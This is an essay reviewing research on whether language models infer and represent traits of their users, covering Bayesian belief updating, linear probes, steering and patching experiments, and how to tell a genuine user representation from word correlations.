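$$\log \frac{p(\text{child} \mid x)}{p(\text{adult} \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(\text{child})}{p(\text{adult})} + \log \frac{p(x \mid \text{child})}{p(x \mid \text{adult})}$$

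In the example, this is $-2.2 + 3.0 = 0.8$. A second, independent remark of the same kind would add another 3.0 and raise the probability of a child to about 0.98. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) built a formula of this kind for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the probabilities of the model's answers. But the hidden variable was a persona that the model adopted in its own answers, not a trait of its user.

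### Whether networks keep such a guess

All of this describes an ideal predictor. A network might get close to the same predictions by rules of thumb about the last few words, without ever computing $p(z \mid x)$. To find out, researchers have used artificial sources whose hidden states they know. A hidden Markov model is a source that moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. An observer who knows how the source works holds a list of probabilities $\eta$, one for each state, and on seeing symbol $x$ updates it to

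$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the source, starting from one state, emits $x$ and moves to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. The child example is the special case in which the hidden state never changes. $\eta$ starts as $(0.10, 0.90)$ in that example, and the matrix for the remark has 0.20 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

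Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, ran the experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein cite, in which small Transformers trained on such sources came to encode $\eta$. For one source, many values of $\eta$ give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The distances between the network's representations fitted the distances between the true values of $\eta$ well ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the differences in next-symbol predictions poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). Although the network was trained to predict only the next symbol, it kept information relevant to predicting later ones. A language model's guess that the user is a child could likewise persist through a stretch of conversation where it didn't affect the wording.

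Those networks had been trained on only a single source. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long strings of letters from 40 artificial sources, with no further training. Linear probes recovered $\eta$ with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. Balcells and colleagues also overwrote the part of the hidden states that the probes had identified. Predictions stayed about as good when the new values encoded the right belief, and became much worse when they encoded an unrelated one. The models needed 5,000 to 10,000 letters before their predictions levelled off, far more than most people type into a chatbot. But they had to learn an unfamiliar source from scratch, whereas pretraining has already exposed them to a great deal of writing by children and adults.

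*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary prose. A language model wrote it while being steered along one of eight unrelated directions, with a switch about every twenty tokens. A small Transformer then learned from this text alone. A probe on its hidden states identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. A comparison model trained on text with switches in no particular order still reached 52% on the same documents. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from recognising the active direction's effect on the text, and only a little from learning how the direction tends to change.

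These experiments make it more plausible that a network could form an estimate of a speaker and update it as the text continues. But the hidden variables in the experiments were not people, and the results don't show how much a network will infer about a speaker.

### From the writer to the person addressed

None of Andreas's three steps involves a reader. His toy authors have no audience, and the Amazon reviewers write for the general public, so neither case is evidence that a language model represents its dialogue partner. The argument needs a further step, from inferring who wrote the text to representing who will read the reply.

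*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and adds that the same person may write formally at work and casually with friends. Predicting someone's words therefore requires both the persona and the situation, and the reader is a large part of the situation. In Andreas's terms, the reader affects the text through $B$, which includes the writer's possibly mistaken beliefs about the reader. If a doctor takes a visiting surgeon for a nervous layman, the best prediction of her next sentence is something she would say to a nervous layman.

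Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting a forum discussion requires simulating the participants, including their goals and personalities. Strictly, this gives a model of each participant as a writer, but a network could easily reuse it to represent that participant as a reader when someone replies to them.

Whether modelling both sides of a conversation improves prediction depends on how much people adapt to each other. Suppose a reply begins "Whales are mammals, like", and the next word is "dogs" with probability 0.30 in replies to children and 0.02 in replies to adults. The user's remark then raises the correct probability of "dogs" from about 0.05 to 0.21. If people wrote "dogs" equally often to everybody, information about the user would not improve this prediction, and training would not teach the network to use it here. People plainly do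 adapt, so training gives some incentive to model both sides.

Modeling the reader may improve prediction less than it seems to, because the reply itself soon gives the same information. After "They swim up and breathe air through a hole", a predictor can detect the short words and continue in that style. A model of the reader should help most in the first few words of a reply, and later at points where the content depends on something about that particular reader.

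Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, build directly on Andreas. They treat a pretrained model as a mixture of possible speakers, with $z$ standing for a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals. They test how well models predict what the human says next in conversations ranging from Reddit threads to chats with AI systems. Pretrained models predicted the human turns about as well as their own output. Versions with assistant training predicted their own output very well but the human turns markedly less well. This fits the idea that pretraining teaches a model about speakers, although a model could match the overall distribution of human turns without inferring much about the individual speaker.

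### What human approval would reward

Developers then train assistants on ratings of their replies, which arguably rewards user modelling further. Suppose raters score two possible replies from 0 to 1, depending on who asked. The last two columns give each reply's expected score, using the earlier probabilities of 0.10 and 0.69 that the user is a child.

| Reply | Score if child | Score if adult | Expected before the remark | Expected after the remark |
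|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Technical | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.39 |

A model that ignores the remark does best by always giving the technical reply. It would do better by using the remark to decide when to switch, so training on ratings would strengthen whatever hidden state makes it switch. Ratings can reward the use of information about the user even where most people would have replied badly, whereas pretraining rewards it only as far as the people in the transcripts used that information.

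The argument depends on the scores differing between users, so it fails if the raters read strangers' conversations and like the same polished answer every time. Kang and colleagues describe assistant training as pushing towards a single consistent voice, which would work against adaptation. The excerpted results of *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) are consistent with that description.

Programs that simulate users generally did better when developers built them from a pretrained model rather than from an assistant. So assistant training seems to make models worse at *speaking as* the user. It doesn't necessarily make them worse at answering the user, just as a doctor can judge what a patient needs to hear without being able to imitate the patient.

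It is also unclear how much training on human ratings adds to what a model learns in pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes read emotion from pretrained models as accurately as from their assistant versions, so at least that information was present before training on ratings. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) finds a user state that can be read and steered, but this does not show which stage of training produced it. One could test the effect of ratings directly by training two copies of the same pretrained model, one on ratings that depend on who is asking and the other on ratings that don't, and comparing how much each copy's replies depend on what it represents about the user.

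### One network, many agents

Andreas does not think that a language model as a whole is an agent with one set of beliefs. The documents his encyclopedia network produces contradict one another. The network is neither an A-type nor an O-type author, though it can act like either if it starts in the right hidden state. He sees no reason to expect a model that has learned from people who disagree to have a belief about any given proposition. He attributes beliefs only to the specific agents that the model represents in a particular context. The same applies to beliefs about a dialogue partner. A model that continues a quarrel between two people may represent each one's low opinion of the other without holding an opinion of either.

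Assistant training complicates this because the model now speaks mostly as one character. Marks and colleagues hold that this training refines a single persona, the Assistant, and that we should attribute beliefs and goals to this character rather than to the network. They are unsure how fully their view explains assistants' behaviour. They also warn that the representations researchers can interpret may come disproportionately from pretraining, which would make the evidence look too favourable to their view.

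Andreas also acknowledges that the models of 2022 did badly. He opens with a passage in which GPT-3, given a narrator who never ate grilled cheese before his mother died, adds that she always made it for him when he was a child, which no author with coherent beliefs would write. Andreas suggests that many such errors come from failing to infer the writer's state or failing to use it. One possible reason he gives is that text carries no labels for intentions, so training can settle on the wrong hidden variables. He thinks that even a few documents with notes on their writers' beliefs and goals might help. Another possible reason is that the models of the time could take in only a few thousand tokens, too few to describe a person's whole state of mind. This limit has since risen a great deal, and one of the small open models that Balcells and colleagues tested accepts 262,144 tokens.

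His remaining worry is that Transformers may not have enough computation to plan what to say to reach a goal. Planning programs usually search through branching possibilities for as long as they need, but a Transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token. It can write out intermediate steps, but these use up space in the context. The experiments he reviews are all in English and, as he admits, cover only narrow slices of belief, desire and intention. The clearest intention in them is to praise or criticise a product, which is much simpler than working out what to tell a child so that she stops thinking whales are fish.

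## How to tell a representation or a plan from a correlation

Andreas gives reasons to expect a text predictor to track who is speaking and why. Whether a particular model does this for the person it is answering is an empirical question, and most findings fit several explanations. The table orders findings from weakest to strongest evidence, and each finding rules out the explanation that the one above it leaves open.

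| Finding | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Replies vary with the partner | The partner's words trigger associated words, and nothing inside represents the partner |
| A probe can read the property from hidden states | The text gives the property away, and the probe does the rest |
| The probe beats a simple predictor that sees only the text | The network computes the property but never uses it |
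| Changing the state changes replies as predicted | The change merely promotes certain words |
| The same state affects several different tasks | The model has information about its partner but no aim |
| The state helps to choose words that lead to a goal | The goal may have nothing to do with the partner's mind |

### Replies that vary with the partner

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for "the exchange rate with the U.S. dollar". A model that takes the user to be French will quote the euro rate. Choi and colleagues conclude that the model has inferred something about the user if it also answers "What is the capital?" with "Paris", and gives answers for Japan when the user mentions Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing instead.

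"Eiffel Tower" and "euro" often occur in the same texts, so one could raise the probability of the other directly. Viegas (2024) frames the question as "a world model or a word model". In her example, a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", which leads a probe to classify the user as wealthy. The probe may have picked up an attribute of the user or only of the words.

Failures are hard to interpret too. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that people who have an ability often still make mistakes because of limited memory or attention, and the same could be true of language models. A model that gives a child and an adult the same reply might still represent the difference between them.

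Behaviour is nevertheless what tells researchers which property to look for inside the model. A model can be wrong about its user, so a probe for its partner model should match what the model takes to be true, even where that is false. Choi and colleagues therefore define a *revealed belief*. They continue a conversation $x$ with follow-up questions such as "Where can I go to renew my driver's license?" and collect the model's replies $y_1, \dots, y_N$. A second language model then judges which value of the attribute, if any, each reply assumes. The average

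$$p(a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{\text{judge}}(a \mid y_i)$$

gives the strength of the belief that the attribute has value $a$. If the judge gives "French" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2 for four replies, the revealed belief in "French" is 0.7.

Follow-up questions can distort the answer. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 models to "write a story about me in 3rd person", the main character was almost always female, whoever the user was. For real conversations, they found only two requests that worked well, one for a mock Wikipedia biography box and one for a mock obituary, and these worked only for gender and only in the smaller of two models. Models also have defaults, such as assuming that a user is American. Choi and colleagues therefore kept an example in their main training set only if the information about the user made the model give the right value a higher probability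 than it did by default.

### What the text already gives away

Suppose a probe predicts the label "child" from a model's hidden states with 92% accuracy. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, lists three reasons why such a score proves little. A flexible probe can learn the task by itself. Probes can also reach high accuracy on networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Finally, the model may not use the information the probe finds.

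The first two reasons have a common source. A hidden state $H$ is a function of the text $X$ that the network has processed, so for any property $T$

$$I(T; H) \le I(T; X)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality. Anyone who has the text and the network can compute the hidden state, so any prediction from the hidden state is also possible from the text. Processing can lose information about this user but can't create any. (The network's parameters hold general knowledge, such as what a Rolls-Royce costs, but this is knowledge about how to interpret the evidence and adds no evidence about the user.)

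A probe can show that a network has put information from the text into a form that is easier to read, but not that the model has more information than the text contains. For example, a reader can work out the writer's age to within a year or so from "My sister turns three tomorrow and I'm four years older," but a classifier that only counts words can't do the addition. If a simple probe can read the age from the hidden states, the network has probably done the addition.

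Garg measures this with two reference points. The *floor* is the score that a simple predictor reaches from declared features of the input, such as short sequences of words. The *ceiling* is the best score that anything could reach from the full input. The difference between them is the *headroom*, and the probe's result is the share of it that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

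In an invented case, the floor is 0.90, the ceiling is 0.98 and the probe score is 0.92. The headroom is 0.08 and the probe is 0.02 above the floor, so $U = 0.25$. On other conversations, where less can be inferred from the words, the floor might be 0.50 and the probe score 0.74. With the same ceiling, $U$ is 0.5, so the score of 0.74 is better evidence than the score of 0.92.

This changes how to interpret the research on Othello-GPT, which Goldstein and Levinstein treat as their main example of representation. In Othello, a move flips some of the opponent's discs, so a disc's colour can change after it is placed. Garg built a floor from who placed each disc, ignoring the flips, and it was correct for 80% of the squares. A linear probe for "black, white or empty" reached only 74%, which makes $U$ negative. (A nonlinear probe recovered 45% of the headroom.) But when the categories were "mine,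 theirs or empty", relative to the player to move, a linear probe reached 99% against a floor of 81%. The network does compute the flips, but in terms of "mine" and "theirs", which the original linear probe did not use.

The ceiling for Othello is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. For conversations, nobody knows how well a perfect reader could tell children from adults. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 in such cases, which can only make $U$ too low. The floor is a bigger worry. A result described as "better than the text alone" is only better than one particular way of reading the text, and a better simple predictor would raise the floor.

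Headroom can disappear for two reasons. If a user writes "I'm nine", the floor rises to the ceiling, and a probe can't show that the network inferred anything. Garg finds that this largely accounts for published probe scores on the traits of role-played users. If the user asks only for a pasta recipe, the ceiling falls to the floor, and a poor score is no evidence against a partner model. Garg produced such a case with small Transformers that had learned to pool the results of noisy studies. On noisier data, the ceiling for one hidden quantity fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. $U$ rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower score was not evidence that the representation had deteriorated.

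One remedy is to test a probe on text whose wording differs from that of its training text. Garg did this with published probes for whether a statement is true. A baseline that used only the words, trained on statements comparing numbers, scored at chance (0.49) on statements about Spanish–English translation, whereas the probes reached 0.97. For partner models, the equivalent would be to train a probe on text from children talking about school and test it on text from children talking about whales.

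### From reading a state to changing it

A probe that beats the baseline still doesn't show that the model uses the information. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond doesn't represent the word. They report three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories place on representation. The state has to carry information about something, which is the only condition probes address. It also has to influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it has to be able to *misrepresent*.

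Choi and colleagues turn the first two conditions into criteria for partner models. Let $\hat{A}(h)$ be the value that a decoder reads from the hidden states $h$. *Consistency* requires $\hat{A}(h)$ to match the revealed belief. *Control* requires that when researchers change the hidden states so that the decoded value becomes $a'$, the revealed belief also becomes $a'$. For instance, if they change the decoded value from "female" to "male", advice on what to wear to a wedding should change to match.

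Conversations in which the model misrepresents the user are the most informative. Suppose an adult writes in simple prose and the model replies as if to a child. A decoder that outputs "adult" has found information about the user that the model isn't using, whereas one that outputs "child" has found something closer to how the model represents the user.

A probe can meet the consistency criterion but fail the control criterion. Kamdar (2025) predicted a user's beliefs from a model's hidden states with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for a word-based classifier. This closes about 57% of the gap between the classifier and perfect accuracy ($U \approx 0.57$ with the ceiling set to 1). But neither steering nor patching reliably controlled the model's behavior. Choi and colleagues found that a single middle layer was often enough to read a user's attributes, but reliable steering needed a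 decoder that covered all layers at once. They add that meeting both criteria does not guarantee finding the model's "true" representation, which may not be a well-defined object.

### How interventions mislead

An intervention might change too little or too much. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call it *complete* if it fully changes the target property and *selective* if it leaves other properties alone. They combine the two scores, $C$ and $S$, as

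$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

so that an edit with $C = 0.9$ and $S = 0.3$ gets only 0.45, and an edit that does nothing gets zero despite being perfectly selective. They tested methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". An edit should change whether the model treats "boy" as singular without changing how it treats "keys", and separate probes checked both. Every method traded one virtue against the other, and none was reliable in all layers. Methods that try to *remove* a property did far worse than methods that replace one value with another. BERT is an old model and grammatical number is a simple property, so the problem is unlikely to be milder for something as diffuse as a user's age.

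Steering can also change a model's answers simply by disturbing the model, so a success rate means little without knowing how often random directions change the answers and how often steering one trait changes answers about others. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, random directions changed 13% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the user and 27% of Qwen3-8B's. In Llama, steering towards a new value of one trait changed 78% of the answers about that trait, but it also changed 37% of the answers about the other twelve.

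Another danger is that the edit acts on the words directly. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, worry that a probe may draw the line between singular and plural where the model doesn't. Their method dispenses with the probe and moves the hidden state in whatever direction most favours one chosen word over another. In the last layer, that direction is simply

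$$\Delta h \propto w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$$

where $w$ is the list of numbers the network uses to score each word as a possible output. This is a good way to change the output, but it would turn "is" into "are" even in a network that had no representation of number. A direction taken from conversations with children might work similarly, by promoting "mum" and "dogs". The prediction should therefore concern something that the data behind the direction did not contain, such as whether the reply explains what a mammal is.

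Steering can also insert a concept that the model was not using. The forum post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that Llama-3.2-3B encodes the user's age but seldom acts on it. Steering the model towards the user's age group made its replies fit the user's age better, so the model can respond to that direction even though the direction had not produced its ordinary replies. To show that a model is using such a representation, researchers have to start from a reply that already suits a child, change the represented age from "child" to "adult" at a strength that occurs naturally, and see whether the adaptation disappears.

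Patching avoids unnatural values because it copies states from real runs, but it copies everything at the chosen location. Millière and Buckner describe a patch from "The capital of France is" into "The capital of Germany is" that makes the model answer "Paris". The copied state might encode the country or already encode the answer. To tell which, researchers have to patch at different layers and tokens and ask about something other than the capital.

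A failed patch is also ambiguous. Kamdar prevented the final token from drawing on the passage that had established the user's belief. The accuracy of the probe for that belief fell almost to chance, while the accuracy of the probe for the actual facts stayed above 80%. This suggests that the model retrieves the belief when needed rather than carrying it forward. If so, a patch at one later token might have no effect because the tokens after it draw on the original passage again.

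### One state, several tasks

A state that only promotes certain words should have narrow effects. Changing a state that represents the user as a child should affect the model's choice of examples, units of measurement and advice about bedtime, even though these share no vocabulary. The revealed belief already has some of this breadth, since it combines answers to different questions.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) measures how well a single underlying belief accounts for many of a model's responses to the same case. In the best models, the probability a model stated when asked one direct question recovered over 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all its responses. In weak models, the stated probability was a much worse summary, and the underlying belief was much less coherently related to the models' behavior. Because these results concern only outputs,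 they do not show that one internal state lies behind the responses. To show that, researchers would have to alter a candidate state and check that the stated probability and the other responses change together.

Effects across many tasks aren't enough to show a representation, because noise affects every task. Wilder's newsletter essay *do llms have beliefs* makes the related point that a system's behaviour can be perfectly predictable without the system having beliefs. On this view, the responses must follow from a belief in an intelligible way. For example, replacing "child" with "adult" should change the advice about bedtime but not the answer to 7 × 8.

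### Forward and backward planning

A state can pass all of these tests without being part of a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) proposes two further conditions for latent planning. Suppose a model has read $n$ tokens, and a hidden state represents a word or concept $t$. In *forward planning*, this state causes the model to output $t$ at position $n + k$, where $k > 1$, so $t$ is not the next token. In *backward planning*, the state also causes the model to output earlier words that prepare for $t$.

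They illustrate the need for such conditions with a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on the hidden state at "4" could predict with complete accuracy that "10" will come three numbers later. But at that point the network needs only the current number and the rule of adding two, and the probe itself can learn that 4 goes with 10. An intervention could also mislead, since changing the stored "4" to "14" would change the later "10" to "20". But the state represents 4, and the model does not write 6 and 8 *in order to* reach 10, since it would write them whatever came afterwards.

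Forward planning can also occur without backward planning. When a model processes "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may prevent it from outputting "Austin" later. But the model would output the intervening "is" either way. After "Someone who handles financial records is", however, the next word could be "a" or "an", and "an" is correct only because "accountant" follows. A state that represents "accountant" and produces "an" therefore meets the second condition. Hanna and Ameisen had to check that the planning features weren't promoting "an" directly, so they froze the other features while changing the planning ones.

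Hanna and Ameisen also tested a claim by other researchers that models plan the content of stories. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for another that introduced a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well for some models. They then replaced every layer's hidden state at that token with the states from a different story. The other story's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal did not change. This result alone may not rule out planning, because later tokens could still attend to the original story. But the wording before the animal also showed no sign of preparing for it. In one sentence "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage, and "small, curious" could describe many other animals.

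Backward planning is harder to measure when the preparation takes several words, because few phrases permit only one ending. Hanna and Ameisen address this for rhymes by steering the model towards a new word, keeping the words it writes before that word, and testing whether they make the new word more likely than the original wording did. If they don't, the steering has changed the final word and perhaps the words before it, but the model did not choose those earlier words to lead to the final one.

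Neither condition involves a listener, and a model that chooses "an" because "accountant" comes next is only following grammar. To test for a goal that concerns the partner, researchers could use patching to replace the model's representation of the child's mistaken belief about whales with one of the correct belief. If the model had planned "mammals" to correct her, the state for that word should weaken before the reply begins. Researchers could also leave the mistaken belief in place and prevent the model from writing "mammals". If the model was trying to correct her, it should find another way to tell her that whales aren't fish.

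## Whether models represent the traits of their users

Age, gender, education and income are convenient traits to start with when looking for a partner model, because people's writing often reveals them, researchers can label them, and a good answer sometimes depends on them. Language models can clearly guess them. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 research post, reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo accurately inferred demographic facts about essay authors from the text alone. But unlike these authors, chatbot users are writing to the model, and they seldom ask it to guess their traits the way the researchers did.

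A chatbot can also reveal a guess about its user without being asked. In French, "you are ready" has a masculine and a feminine form, so a reply containing the phrase has to use one of them. In English the guess is more likely to affect what the reply recommends, and often it doesn't show at all. Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce wrote short notes about imaginary users, such as "You're conversing with someone who fits in exercise a few times each month." They paired each note with a question whose answer should depend on the trait, such as how many calories to eat per day. Of about 399,000 pairs, only 79,000 (a fifth) led Llama-3.1-8B to replies that revealed the right value more strongly than the model's default did. For the 70-billion-parameter version the share was about a quarter. Some of the pairs were poor, which lowers both figures. Still, a model often gives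 an answer that would suit anybody, even when it has been given a description of its user.

### Probes and steering in Llama-2-Chat

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) was the first detailed study of how a chatbot represents its users' traits. Chen, Wu and colleagues examined Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat-13B. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, then trained linear probes to identify these traits from Llama-2-Chat's hidden states.

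The researchers trained two kinds of probe. *Reading* probes used a hidden state from after an added prompt asking the model about the user, and were right 94 to 98% of the time. *Control* probes used a hidden state from the end of the user's message, before any such prompt, and were right 91 to 96% of the time. The reading probes' higher accuracy is unsurprising, because the model is about to name the trait at that point. The control probes are more relevant to ordinary conversation.

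The researchers used the control probes for steering, which succeeded on 93 to 100% of 30 test questions per trait. One question was about travelling to Hawaii. When they steered the model towards a user of high socioeconomic status, it mentioned direct flights. When they steered it towards low status, it offered only connecting flights, although the question was the same. A user who got the second answer would have no way of knowing what the model had left out. (With 30 questions, 93% means 28 successes, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 98%.)

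### How much the wording gives away

Using the conversations that Chen, Wu and colleagues had released, Garg tested how well the labels could be predicted without a language model. He fitted a linear classifier to counts of single words, pairs of words and short strings of letters. The first three columns of scores below are for conversations from both role-players together. For the last column, the classifier was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's.

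| Trait | Guessing | Word counts | Reading probe | Control probe | Word counts, across role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The reading probes did about as well as the word counts, within the margin of error for every trait, and the control probes did slightly worse. Counting words only in the user's messages gave nearly the same results, so the signs of the traits are in what the role-players wrote. GPT-3.5 had instructions to sound like somebody of a certain age, and presumably put many signs of that age in its messages. The drop in the last column suggests that the word counts also relied on patterns specific to the program playing the user.

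These accuracies therefore can't establish that Llama-2-Chat has a user model, and Garg stresses that they can't show it lacks one either. The word counts already predicted 98% of the ages correctly, so a better predictor could gain at most two percentage points. Each trait had between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations, and Garg tested on a fifth of them, so two points amount to between 12 and 18 conversations. Even if Llama-2-Chat had represented every user fully and accurately, the age probe could hardly have scored higher than it did.

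The cross-source test would be a fairer test of the probes. For gender, the word-count baseline drops from 0.92 to 0.76, so the room for improvement grows from 0.08 to 0.24. If a probe trained on GPT-3.5's role-play scored 0.93 on Llama-2-Chat's, it would have found something that the word counts missed. Conversations with real people who weren't playing a role would be an even better test.

### What remains of the steering result

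Garg's method does not test whether a model uses what a probe finds, so it does not refute the steering result. Adding a direction to the hidden states changed the model's answers even though the wording of the questions stayed the same. Word counts therefore can't explain the change, however easy the training labels were to guess.

It is less certain what the direction represents. If the supposedly poor users in the role-played conversations kept mentioning budgets and discounts, a direction learned from them might represent "talk about saving money" rather than "this user is poor", and either would favour connecting flights. To separate the two, one could steer towards low status and ask a question for which a poor user needs something other than money-saving tips, such as which benefits she can claim or whether a scholarship covers her rent. If the direction represents the user's poverty,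 the model should bring up entitlements that a rich user would not have, whereas if it represents only saving money, the model would presumably recommend a cheaper flat.

There is also the question of whether the model uses this direction when nobody is steering it. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up study of several open chatbots, address this with causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular intermediate step. Let $t$ be the user's trait as it appears in the conversation, $M(t)$ the internal state this produces, and $Y(t, m)$ the reply when the conversation shows trait $t$ but the state has value $m$. The total effect of changing the trait from $t_0$ to $t_1$ is

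$$\mathbb{E}[Y(t_1, M(t_1))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(t_0, M(t_0))]$$

and the part that passes through the state is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(t_0, M(t_1))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(t_0, M(t_0))]$$

In an invented example, a model leaves out direct flights in 60% of conversations with a user who seems poor and 10% of those with a user who seems rich, a total effect of 50 percentage points. The researcher then reruns the rich user's conversations, changing only the internal state to the value it would have had for the poor user. If the model now leaves out direct flights in 40% of them, 30 of the 50 points pass through that state. The remaining 20-point effect does not depend on that state, and perhaps particular words in the conversation directly affect particular words in the reply.

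The researchers' poster for the study (2025) describes two steps. The first uses linear probes to measure how traits in the input affect the internal representation. The second changes the activations and measures the effect on the reply. The team concludes that the user model causally affects the responses. This method improves on steering alone because it starts from differences between conversations. But the first step again relies on probes, and ChatGPT and Llama still role-play the conversations because real data are scarce. The first step could therefore measure how a caricature's wording affects the hidden states, rather than how a user's age does. Chen and colleagues make a related point, calling the analysis delicate because the cues are subtle and other variables interfere.

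It may seem odd that the control probes were the ones used for steering when the reading probes were more accurate. But accuracy is a poor guide to control. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, and in all of them the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best changed it. Steering worked better with directions close to the difference $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ between the average hidden states for the two classes. A textbook result suggests why. If both classes vary around their averages in the same way, with covariance $\Sigma$, the best linear probe points along

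$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes the probe discount anything that varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the trait. Vocabulary, for instance, depends on a user's age but also on the topic, so a good probe for age might give it little weight. Later layers may still rely on vocabulary, and if they do, a push along $w$ would largely miss what they respond to. Nobody has shown that this happens with user traits, but the possibility is a reason not to treat a weak steering effect from a good probe as proof that the model ignores the trait.

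### When a probe doubts that a mother is a woman

A probe's output can also differ from anything the model could reasonably be said to believe. *What gives you away*, a forum post from 2026, replicates the dashboard study's probes and reports that they give a neutral message a 0.94 probability of coming from a man. That probability rises to 0.996 if the user mentions being a "dad of three" and falls to 0.50 if the user mentions being a "mum of three".

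In log-odds of "male", the neutral message scores +2.75, the father's +5.5 and the mother's 0. The two phrases therefore shift the score equally in opposite directions, as Bayes' rule would require for two equally strong clues, and the mother's message ends up at even odds only because the starting point is so far towards "male". This type of probe adds up log-odds whatever numbers it gets, so the pattern is no evidence that the network itself reasons this way. The starting point could reflect a strong prior in the model that its users are men, but it could also come from the probe, whose constant term was fitted to training conversations that are not much like a single neutral message.

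The reading of 0.50 for the mother is hard to accept as the model's belief, because any current chatbot can answer correctly if asked whether a mum of three is a woman. The post suggests that the reading would probably move towards "female" if the conversation went on. That may be right, but it would be better to ask the model for a short biography of the user after that one message and see which pronoun it uses. If it writes "she", the probe is wrong about the model, however accurate it was on the training conversations.

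Probe readings can also change quickly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* found that the age reading in Llama-3.2-3B changed at once when the user announced that somebody else was now typing, and within one or two turns when the new user simply started writing. An observer who assumed the user's age was fixed, and had seen ten turns of evidence for an adult, would need about as much contrary evidence to revise that estimate. So either the model allows for a change of user, or the probe mostly responds to the style of the latest message. The instant change after an announcement somewhat favours the first explanation, though an announcement also contains words about age.

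### Decoding what the model assumes

Choi and colleagues label most of their training data with the model's revealed belief, meaning what its replies show it to be assuming about the user, rather than with facts about a real user, such as age. Their main dataset, SynthSys, covers 80 traits, from exercise habits to marital status. It consists of the roughly one-fifth of note-and-question pairs in which the replies revealed a belief.

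Their probe is a language model. The method comes from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026), which trains a copy of the model under study to answer questions about hidden states. The copy receives the states in place of ordinary words, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" Because the copy answers in language, it can be used for many traits, including some that were not in its training data.

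If a decoder like this receives the hidden states over a note that says the user is a woman, it can answer correctly just by recovering the word "woman". Pan and colleagues therefore often withhold the states over the instruction and supply only those over the text that follows. In their example, the model is told to be a pirate and then asked "What color is the sky?", and the decoder has to identify the pirate persona from the states over the question. Those states can contain the persona because attention heads carry information forward from earlier text.

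In one test, hidden instructions told the target model to pretend to be one of 25 scientists. The decoder, which had only the hidden states from the user's part of the dialogue, identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4, which had the complete dialogue. The target model had read the instruction and GPT-4 had not, so this result doesn't show that the hidden states contained more than the text. The scientist was also the assistant's character, not the user's, so the test is relevant to user models only in showing that the method can recover something a reader of the conversation would miss.

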